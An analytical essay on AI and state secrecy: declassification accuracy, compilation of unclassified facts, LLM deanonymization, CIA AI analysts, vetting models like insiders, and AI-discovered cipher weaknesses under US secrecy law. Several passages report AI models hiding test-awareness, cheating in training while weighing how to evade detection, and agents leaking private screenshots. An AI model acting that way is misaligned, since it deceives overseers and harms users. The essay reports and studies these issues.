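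The 99.5% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because only about 2% of the 1998 cables ultimately had to stay secret. A program that released every cable would have been right about 98% of the time. Out of 100,000 cables, the retrained model would have marked about 91,000 for release. If reviewers would have held back 0.5% of those, the model would have wrongly marked about 455 sensitive cables for release while about 2,000 stayed protected, so it would have missed nearly a fifth of the cables that needed protection. This estimate rests on about ten disagreements in a sample of 2,037, so the true share could be roughly 10% to 30%.

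The harm was probably small, because the cables were 25 years old and people still read a fifth of them. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), and the department said people would always remain part of the process. ACME's job is harder because the Air Force wants it to help commanders share data during operations, when a wrongly released report may describe where a ship is now.

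State's program also differs from a chatbot. The American Historical Association explains that it sorts documents into categories and does not generate anything. It produces a score, so it can't add a remark about barking that was in neither document, as ChatGPT did with the Omigars and Drevils. Its mistakes are easy to define and count, which makes it much closer to the ordinary software that defenders of the neutral-tool view have in mind.

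Choosing the right level for a document is harder than choosing whether to release it. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a September 2025 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton trained models to mark declassified government documents with levels such as Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret. They had to watch for old markings left in the text, because a model could use those instead of the document's content. Their best model, DeBERTa, correctly marked just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. It is small and several years old, and they had little training data. A current model given the relevant classification guide would probably do better, and Gelbard and Hamilton recommend trying something like that.

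### What 99% accuracy would mean for the backlog

An error rate of 1% over 140 million pages would produce 1.4 million wrong decisions. How bad that would be depends on which decisions they were. Suppose that 2% of the pages need protection, as with State's cables. That makes 2.8 million sensitive pages and 137.2 million harmless ones. Two programs could then both be 99% accurate:

| | Sensitive pages released | Harmless pages withheld |
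|---|---|---|
| Program A | 28,000 | 1,372,000 |
| Program B | 1,400,000 | 0 |

Most of Program A's mistakes are to withhold harmless documents. Historians and allies lose access to many of these, but a later reviewer can still release them. Program B releases half the secrets in the archive, and nobody can take them back once a foreign intelligence service has a copy. If the Pentagon announces that ACME is 99% accurate, the figure will mean little unless the Pentagon also reports the two error rates separately.

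Engineers can shift a program from B towards A by lowering the score at which it sends a page to a person, which gives people more to read. At two minutes a page, reading the whole backlog would take about 2,300 working years. If a program decided 80% of the pages, as State's did, the rest would take about 470 working years, or about 47 people working for a decade. There will therefore be pressure to send people fewer pages, and someone will have to decide how many more secrets can be released by mistake in exchange for less reading.

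### When harmless facts add up to a secret

Scores for single pages don't address the problem of compilation. Suppose that three unclassified documents about a stretch of coast contain these facts:

- A contract notice mentions that replacing a bearing at North Head radar station will take 36 hours, with the radar switched off throughout.
- A road notice warns that a crane will block the lane to North Head from 6 a.m. on Tuesday.
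- A staff email mentions that South Head, the next station along, is shut all week for rewiring.

The crane is probably there for the bearing. If so, the North Head radar will be off from 6 a.m. on Tuesday to 6 p.m. on Wednesday. The South Head radar would normally cover the gap, but it is off too, so the bay will have no radar coverage for 36 hours. The government would reasonably want to keep that secret, even though each of the three documents was properly marked as unclassified. A program that scored the documents one at a time would release all three.

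Suppose a duty officer asks a model to draft an email telling the town police about the road closure. The model has access to all three documents and adds a last line: "Please note that the bay will be without radar cover until Wednesday evening." The officer skims the draft and sends it over an unclassified network.

The officer is responsible for sending an email with a visible sentence about radar in it. But the officer had asked only about a road, may never have seen the other two documents, and had no marking to serve as a warning. The agency also bears some of the blame, because it gave the model all three documents and let the model's drafts go out on an unclassified network after a single reading. The supplier, which never saw the documents, had trained the model to volunteer useful context. A defender of the neutral-tool view could argue that a keen junior might have written the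 same line, and that the officer would have had to catch that too. But the junior would at least have had a clearance and training in what not to write. A model has no legal duty of its own, so if it joins facts unasked, the people who deployed it and the people who use it are responsible for the result.

There may have been no correct marking for the model to apply. If no guide covers simultaneous radar shutdowns, an official with original classification authority has to decide whether the combination is secret, and nobody has asked one. ACME could store that decision once an official had made it, but it couldn't store one for every combination in advance, because even 1,000 unclassified facts can be grouped in threes in about 166 million ways. At most, a model could properly stop and refer the sentence to an official, and it would first have to detect that the combination might be secret.

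#### How good models are at joining details

Current models are very good at this kind of work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), the study of pseudonymous accounts that Just Security described, tested an AI agent on posts by 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, summarised what was left, and let the agent search the web. It correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

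In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. They set the system to answer only when confident enough to be right 99% of the time. At that standard, an older method adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings found 0.1% of the matches. Comparing profile summaries by computer found 4.4%. When a language model also reasoned about the most likely candidates, the figure rose to 45.1%.

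People were much easier to identify when they had shared more details. Lermen and colleagues split each film fan's Reddit posts into two sets, as though they came from different accounts, and used an AI system to try to match them. With 90% of its answers correct, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The people in the LinkedIn tests were easier targets than most because they had never tried to hide. Finding a forum user also differs from working out that a bay has no radar cover, though both depend on noticing that scattered details fit together. Lermen and colleagues point out that the models used the same clues a skilled investigator would. The difference was the cost, at $1.50 to $6 per correct identification in the first test.

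AI makes it easier to combine facts, which gives the neutral-tool view some support, since tools are meant to make work easier. But the rules on compilation developed when combining facts took an expert's time, and most combinations were safe because nobody would bother to look for them. Wallin raised the same concern about ACME, warning that if it speeds up declassification, an adversary will have more information to combine.

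#### Testing a release before making it

Klein, a former chair of a federal privacy board, recommends that agencies run their own models on a document before releasing it, to see whether a model can guess the blacked-out words or work out a secret by combining many releases. This might work well for the three radar documents. A tester could ask a model, "When is the coast least protected?" and see whether it finds the gap.

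The test can't reproduce everything an adversary could use. Klein notes that Russia and China may hold large collections of stolen US documents, which they could use to train a model to predict redacted text. The size of a redaction box is also a clue, because it shows roughly how many letters it covers. Models are improving quickly too, and an agency can't take back a released document if a later model can work out what was redacted. Klein still opposes a sharp cut in releases, because it would damage public trust in the intelligence agencies.

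Klein suggests releasing a summary of a document instead of a redacted copy. The public would learn the main points, and an adversary would have less text to work from. But readers would have to trust whoever wrote the summary. Intelligence officials will face the same problem as models start to summarise what their own agencies know.

### AI coworkers at the CIA

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. They would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). They would also sort incoming material and point out trends. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence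 report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement, but Defense One's account leaves open whether anyone edited it.

Ellis also said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgments, the short conclusions at the top of an assessment that are often the only part a busy minister or president reads. A junior analyst who drafts them does much of the thinking, even if a senior colleague corrects the draft. The plan to check drafts against tradecraft standards is also weaker if the same model does the drafting and the checking, because it may overlook the same problems in both.

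Omissions from a model's summary are much harder to catch than false statements, which a reader can check against the source. Suppose 200 reports about a border arrive overnight and a model bases its summary on ten of them. Three of the 190 it leaves out mention that field hospitals are stocking up on blood, which is the most important news of the night. The analyst doesn't learn this from the summary, even though every sentence in it is accurate.

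An agency can check for this by having an analyst read a random sample of the discarded reports. If the analyst reads 20 of the 190, the chance of finding at least one of the three is about 28%. If the model made a similar omission every night, the chance of catching it within five nights would be about 81%. The method requires little reading and no knowledge of how the model works, but it is slow, and the analyst would probably miss the warning on the first night.

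### Whether a model is like an insider

Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, argues that agencies should treat such a model as they treat a trusted insider. She bases this on the model's position, and doesn't think models betray anyone for money or ideology. A model that selects and ranks reports has legitimate access to secrets and some discretion over what to do with them. It influences what the agency believes before any analyst has looked at the evidence, and outsiders can't easily see how it made its choices.

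She compares this to the case of Kim Philby, who ran the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6 while spying for Moscow. Besides passing on secrets, Philby helped shape what British and American intelligence believed about the Soviet Union. Graves's other main example, which involves no traitor, is Israeli intelligence in 1973. It had many signs that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but discounted them because it assumed that Egypt would wait until it had air superiority. A model that ranks reports according to a similar assumption could bury the ones that contradict it.

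Graves wants each agency to have officers who do for models what counterintelligence officers do for staff. They would record which files a model used and which reports it helped to write, and compare its behaviour in routine and high-stakes work. They would also vet it again at intervals, as agencies do with cleared employees. Her proposal excludes ordinary failures such as invented facts, which are a problem of accuracy, and break-ins, which are a problem of cybersecurity.

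Agencies re-examine people because people change, for example by running up debts, falling in love or growing bitter. A model with fixed weights doesn't change in these ways, but Graves argues that it still needs vetting again because its circumstances do. Adversaries learn new ways to mislead the model, its maker discovers new faults, and the agency starts using it for more delicate work. These are good reasons, and they suggest vetting a model whenever something relevant happens as well as on a fixed schedule.

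#### The comparison with human analysts

The obvious reply to Graves is that human analysts also select and frame information. They did so long before computers because nobody can read everything. The failures involving Philby and the Israeli officers of 1973 were human ones. If a model leaves out the field hospitals one night in fifty and a tired analyst does so one night in twenty, the agency is better off with the model.

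The model is also easier to test than a human analyst. Testers can give it the same 200 reports a hundred times, in different orders, and see which ones it leaves out. They can plant a report of an imminent attack and see how obscure it has to be before the model misses it. They can change a source's nationality and see whether the ranking changes. An analyst can't be tested this way because they would remember the reports from the first time.

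Graves accepts most of this. She notes that agencies can pause and copy models, study their training data and probe their weights, and concludes that an agency that could inspect a model but chose not to would struggle to defend that choice later. The reply therefore strengthens her case for regular inspection, but it weakens the comparison with Philby, because MI6 could not make copies of him and question each one.

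The tests work less well if a model behaves differently when it recognises them, as Anthropic has found its own models do. Graves describes natural language autoencoders, a technique Anthropic developed to translate some of a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The translations indicated that two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes suspected they were being tested without saying so in their answers. When Mythos Preview cheated in one training task, the translation indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. The translations are partial and could be wrong, but they give an inspector some evidence besides the model's own account. To get them, an agency would need access to the model's weights or the maker's help.

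An analyst with a fixed idea about Egypt affects the work of one desk, and a colleague at the next desk may disagree. If every desk uses the same model, analysts may all receive summaries with the same distortion and mistake their agreement for confirmation. An agency could reduce this risk by having some analysts read the raw reports before any summary, though this would use up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

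The most practical part of Graves's proposal covers what happens after someone finds a fault in the model. The maker can correct the model, but it can't tell the agency which past assessments were wrong or which decisions relied on them. If an agency learned in June that its model had been playing down reports about field hospitals since January, it would have to find every assessment the model had touched and review the ones that mattered. The agency could do this only if it had recorded what the model left out as well as what the model wrote.

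## The cryptographic weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had found flaws in part of the cryptography that keeps internet traffic secure while testing models they had not yet released. The flaws are mathematical, and anyone may study the mathematics, so a model can find them without access to a secret file. An official could have kept the three radar documents away from the model that combined them, because the documents belonged to the government, but permission checks and air gaps offer no protection against discoveries made from public mathematics.

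### What the companies found and what they withheld

The companies told the US government first, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US *post-quantum* standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers and based on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

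A real weakness is not always an immediate danger. Much of today's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer, and nobody has a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of 617 digits. The best published method is commonly estimated to need about 2¹¹² steps, which would take about 165 million years at a billion billion steps a second.

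Suppose a model found a method a million times faster. The same computer would then need 165 years, which is still too long to be practical, but 10,000 such computers could do it in six days. No government owns that many, though the attack would have gone from impossible to extremely expensive. These figures are illustrative. They are consistent with VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, which reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

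Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery two days before the companies' statement. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The confirmation is valuable because the companies have published nothing that outsiders could check. But the centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and it isn't clear whether British mathematicians verified the work themselves.

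Outsiders can only guess which algorithms are involved. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said officials had briefed him. He advised people to assume the worst about anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key encryption. Yet *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA still suggests RSA with a longer, 3,072-bit key as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch. Both pieces of advice could be sound if the attack gets much harder as keys get longer.

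The discoveries are a particular concern for classified networks because, as the NSA warned on December 2, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. If one of them recorded a message about a submarine in 2024, better encryption in 2027 won't protect that copy. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards immediately, although it and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

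### Whether the researchers asked for the weaknesses

The models don't seem to have gone beyond their users' intent when they found these weaknesses, as a model would have if it had broken a cipher while checking an invoice. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release, and to find weaknesses early so that defenders have time to act.

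Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two algorithms. One was HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, which the attack weakened significantly. The other was a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full version has. Neither attack affected a system in use.

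The researchers almost certainly asked for attacks on cryptography, though the companies haven't published the instructions they gave. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were advancing much faster than expected. But a model can produce a surprising result while following instructions, just as a working metal detector can find an unexploded bomb.

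On this evidence, the models were neutral in intent but less so in the information they produced. Their output was much more sensitive than its lack of a marking indicated. No official had marked it because none had known there was anything to mark.

### The reported pause

Besides telling people to change their encryption, the NSA reportedly asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had done so. Anthropic had reportedly been waiting since October, and Google's work had stopped in November. The sources said the NSA was also considering three rules: security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, a first look for the agency at any significant finding, and limits on what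 commercial customers can ask models to break.

The NSA disputes reports that it asked AI labs for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei had also reported a request, but was unsure whether every company complied. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. It would be odd for him to say this if the government had asked for nothing, so some request seems likely, though "pause" may overstate it.

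Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that companies should be careful about when and how they disclose a weakness. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, opposes slowing the research. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Other countries can make the same discoveries, so an American pause may only mean that defenders learn of a weakness after attackers do. Goldwasser discloses in the article that she cofounded a company that sells encryption products. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, similarly argues that restrictions could leave Americans, including their government, more exposed.

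The case for a pause depends on the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it, and the companies are responsible for their own security. A half-finished cryptographic attack stored on a company's server could save a thief years of work. Goldwasser's argument doesn't fully answer this concern, because it is about discoveries that rivals make on their own.

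A long pause is harder to defend. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, which nobody has shown, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Securing the findings while the research continues would address the theft more directly, if the companies can keep a foreign intelligence service out.

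### Who can make a model's discovery secret

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would be formal requirements, or how anyone would enforce them. US law has three main ways to make information secret, and none fits a cipher weakness that a company's model finds.

#### Executive Order 13526

Under the order that governs ordinary classification, an official may classify information only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

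1. Does the official have original classification authority?
2. Does the US government own the information or control it, or did someone produce it by or for the government?
3. Is it about one of the listed subjects, such as military plans, cryptology or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security?
4. Could the official identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do?

A serious weakness in a cipher easily passes the third test and probably the fourth. But it fails the second if a company found it on its own computers, with its own money and for its own purposes. If an NSA analyst used the same model to find the same weakness, the government would have produced the finding, and an official could classify it immediately.

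The NSA can classify its own analysis of what Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government, which may be why Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels. That wouldn't by itself make the companies' own notes classified. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated these findings. The companies could still accept restrictions by contract, and a researcher who takes a clearance signs a promise to protect classified information. The clearance rule that the NSA is reportedly considering would therefore give the government power over researchers, even though it has no clear power over their mathematics.

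The same mathematics has been secret in one place and public in another before. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that now includes the National Cyber Security Centre, worked out the method later known as RSA. Three researchers at MIT found it independently and published it later that decade, while GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997. The existence of his secret paper did not make it a crime to publish theirs.

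#### The Atomic Energy Act

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as *Restricted Data*, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to decide that a particular fact is secret, no matter who discovered it.

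The government tested that idea in court in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works by reading unclassified material, touring weapons plants and asking people questions. The government argued that his conclusions were Restricted Data even though he had no clearance and had not used secret documents. In March, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

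While the appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case in September, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress a secret that a private person worked out from public sources.

A language model works from public text and inference, much as Morland did. Suppose a hobbyist asks a model how hydrogen bombs work, and it correctly fills in a detail that the government has never released. The government reads the Atomic Energy Act to mean that the answer is Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen. The model can't commit a crime, and the hobbyist hasn't necessarily committed one, since the main penalty for passing on such data requires an intention to harm the United States or help a foreign country,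 or good reason to expect that result.

It would also be hard for anyone to find out that the answer was secret. An official who told the hobbyist "that part is classified" would confirm that it was right. If the model had invented the detail and it was wrong, an official who said so would still reveal something by ruling out one design.

Courts may never have to settle whether the act covers a model's output, but the Energy Department claims the power to classify nuclear data that private companies generate. In 2001 it classified an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers. The act doesn't cover cryptography, so the companies' December findings were not born secret.

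#### Invention secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency says that publishing it would harm national security. This applies even to inventors who have never worked for the government or taken its money. Thousands of these orders are in force at any time, and officials review them each year.

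In 1987 the Patent Office imposed one of these orders on three Israeli researchers, including Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, after they applied to patent a way of proving one's identity without revealing a password. It did so even though they had already presented the work at conferences abroad. The government withdrew the order within days. One of Reuters' sources now worries that the government could similarly classify the work of non-American cryptographers at AI companies and forbid them to see it.

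A secrecy order requires a patent application, and a company that finds a flaw in a cipher has little reason to file one, because the flaw is a mathematical fact and can't be patented. Secrecy orders are therefore better suited to a model that designs a new encryption device than to one that breaks existing encryption. Applicants must also name a human inventor, because US patent law doesn't recognize machines as inventors. The Patent Office's 2025 guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, which is close to the view that they are neutral tools.

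The status of a model's output therefore depends on its subject and on who was using the model:

| Output | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act | Invention secrecy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher weakness found by a company for itself | Not unless the government gains ownership or control | No | Only if someone applies for a patent |
| The same weakness found by an NSA analyst | Yes, if an authorised official decides so | No | Only if someone applies for a patent |
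| Encryption device in a company's patent application | Not unless the government gains ownership or control | No | Yes, if a defence agency asks |
| Unreleased bomb detail written for a hobbyist | Not unless the government gains ownership or control | Yes, on the government's reading | No, because the law bars patents on atomic weapons |

The companies' silence about their methods therefore seems largely voluntary. They had good reasons, but a less cautious company might have posted the proof online. The government would then have had to ask a court to stop it, with less legal support than it had against *The Progressive*.

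### Screening nuclear questions

The government has tried to stop models from producing nuclear weapons secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a Top Secret environment in April 2024. Working together was difficult because the NNSA couldn't show Anthropic what was classified, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations.

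They solved it by using signs of danger instead of the secrets themselves. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of features that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups, and tested it on a few hundred artificial prompts. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Anthropic then began using it on real conversations, and it flagged some harmless discussion of news from the Middle East.

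A miss rate of 5.2% is good for a first filter but poor for the only one. If someone rewords a forbidden question 20 times, and each version independently has a 5.2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 66%. In practice, a company would probably notice 19 flagged attempts and close the account. The lack of false alarms is weak evidence because a few hundred prompts can't rule out a 1% rate, and even that rate would matter because far more people ask about reactors and cancer treatment than about bombs.

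Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who objected to how officials judge AI risk, raised a different doubt when *Wired* covered the project. If a model was never trained on sensitive nuclear material, its failure to reveal any may show only that it had none to reveal. This is a fair criticism of the NNSA's tests as a measure of the safeguards, though it would be reassuring if the model had no such material.

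Anthropic and OpenAI say they are now adding safeguards against helping people attack widely used cryptography. This will probably be harder than building a nuclear classifier, which can flag subjects that few people need to discuss in detail. Students, teachers and security testers try to break ciphers every day, and their questions look much like an attacker's. The dangerous part may be a single line of algebra that works where earlier attempts failed, and a filter would have to analyze the mathematics to distinguish it from those attempts.

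The safeguards will also make the models less likely to do what users ask. For much of 2026 the Pentagon objected to suppliers that limited lawful uses of their models, and now the NSA, which belongs to the same department, is reportedly considering limits on what customers may ask. The two positions are consistent if the department objects to a company's restrictions but not to the government's, though both are hard to reconcile with wanting models that simply do what the user asks.

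### Controlling the model itself

If nobody can list a model's dangerous outputs in advance, a government can try to control who gets the model. The United States did this in mid-2026, when it placed export controls on an Anthropic model and later withdrew them. It treated the model itself as sensitive, regardless of how a customer planned to use it.

Similar restrictions have not lasted long. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In the 1990s, according to Reuters, the US government tried to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs but failed.

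Export controls avoid the problem of deciding which answers are secret, but they are crude. Restricting a model because it can attack a cipher cuts foreign customers off from its ordinary uses too, such as translating a contract or planning a school timetable. The rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States as an export, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers, some of whom may have built the restricted model.

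The controls show that officials considered the model powerful, but a powerful tool can still be neutral. Governments also restrict exports of night-vision goggles and precision lathes, which do what their users want. Critics of the neutral-tool view might cite the controls as an admission that a model is more than a tool, but the ones on goggles and lathes show that export restrictions don't imply this.

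### The telescope and the mathematician

The December findings give the critics a better argument. Confining and logging a model protects secrets that already exist, because an agency knows where they are and who may see them. That approach fails when a model can produce new secrets from public mathematics, because the operator can't withhold a sensitive document that the model itself is writing.

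Defenders of the neutral-tool view can answer that people have always used tools to uncover what governments keep secret. Amateur astronomers with binoculars and stopwatches have worked out the orbits of American spy satellites, which the government doesn't publish, and nobody thinks the binoculars are any less neutral for it. A mathematician with a pencil can also find something that a spy agency would rather keep quiet, as the MIT researchers did with RSA.

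The comparison with binoculars is right about intent and values but works less well for information. Binoculars only show a point of light, and a person has to recognise the satellite and calculate its orbit. A model can do the calculation too, so a user may receive a finished attack without understanding it. The mathematician is a closer match in that respect but isn't a tool, because mathematicians can realise what they have found, decide whom to tell, and answer for the decision in court.

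AI models also change how many people can make such discoveries. Perhaps a few hundred mathematicians could find a serious new attack on a major cipher, and many of them know one another and share norms about warning those at risk. A company that sells a model with the same ability could give it to millions of customers who don't know those norms. That is a good reason for safeguards, but it would apply equally to any widely available tool that exposes secrets, such as a cheap telescope that could read documents through an office window.

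In December, human researchers read what the models had produced, recognised its importance, told the government and kept the methods to themselves. An agent with permission to publish code might have put the attack in a public repository overnight, even without a bad motive, if its task included sharing its results. Other agents uploaded thousands of private screenshots while doing routine work.
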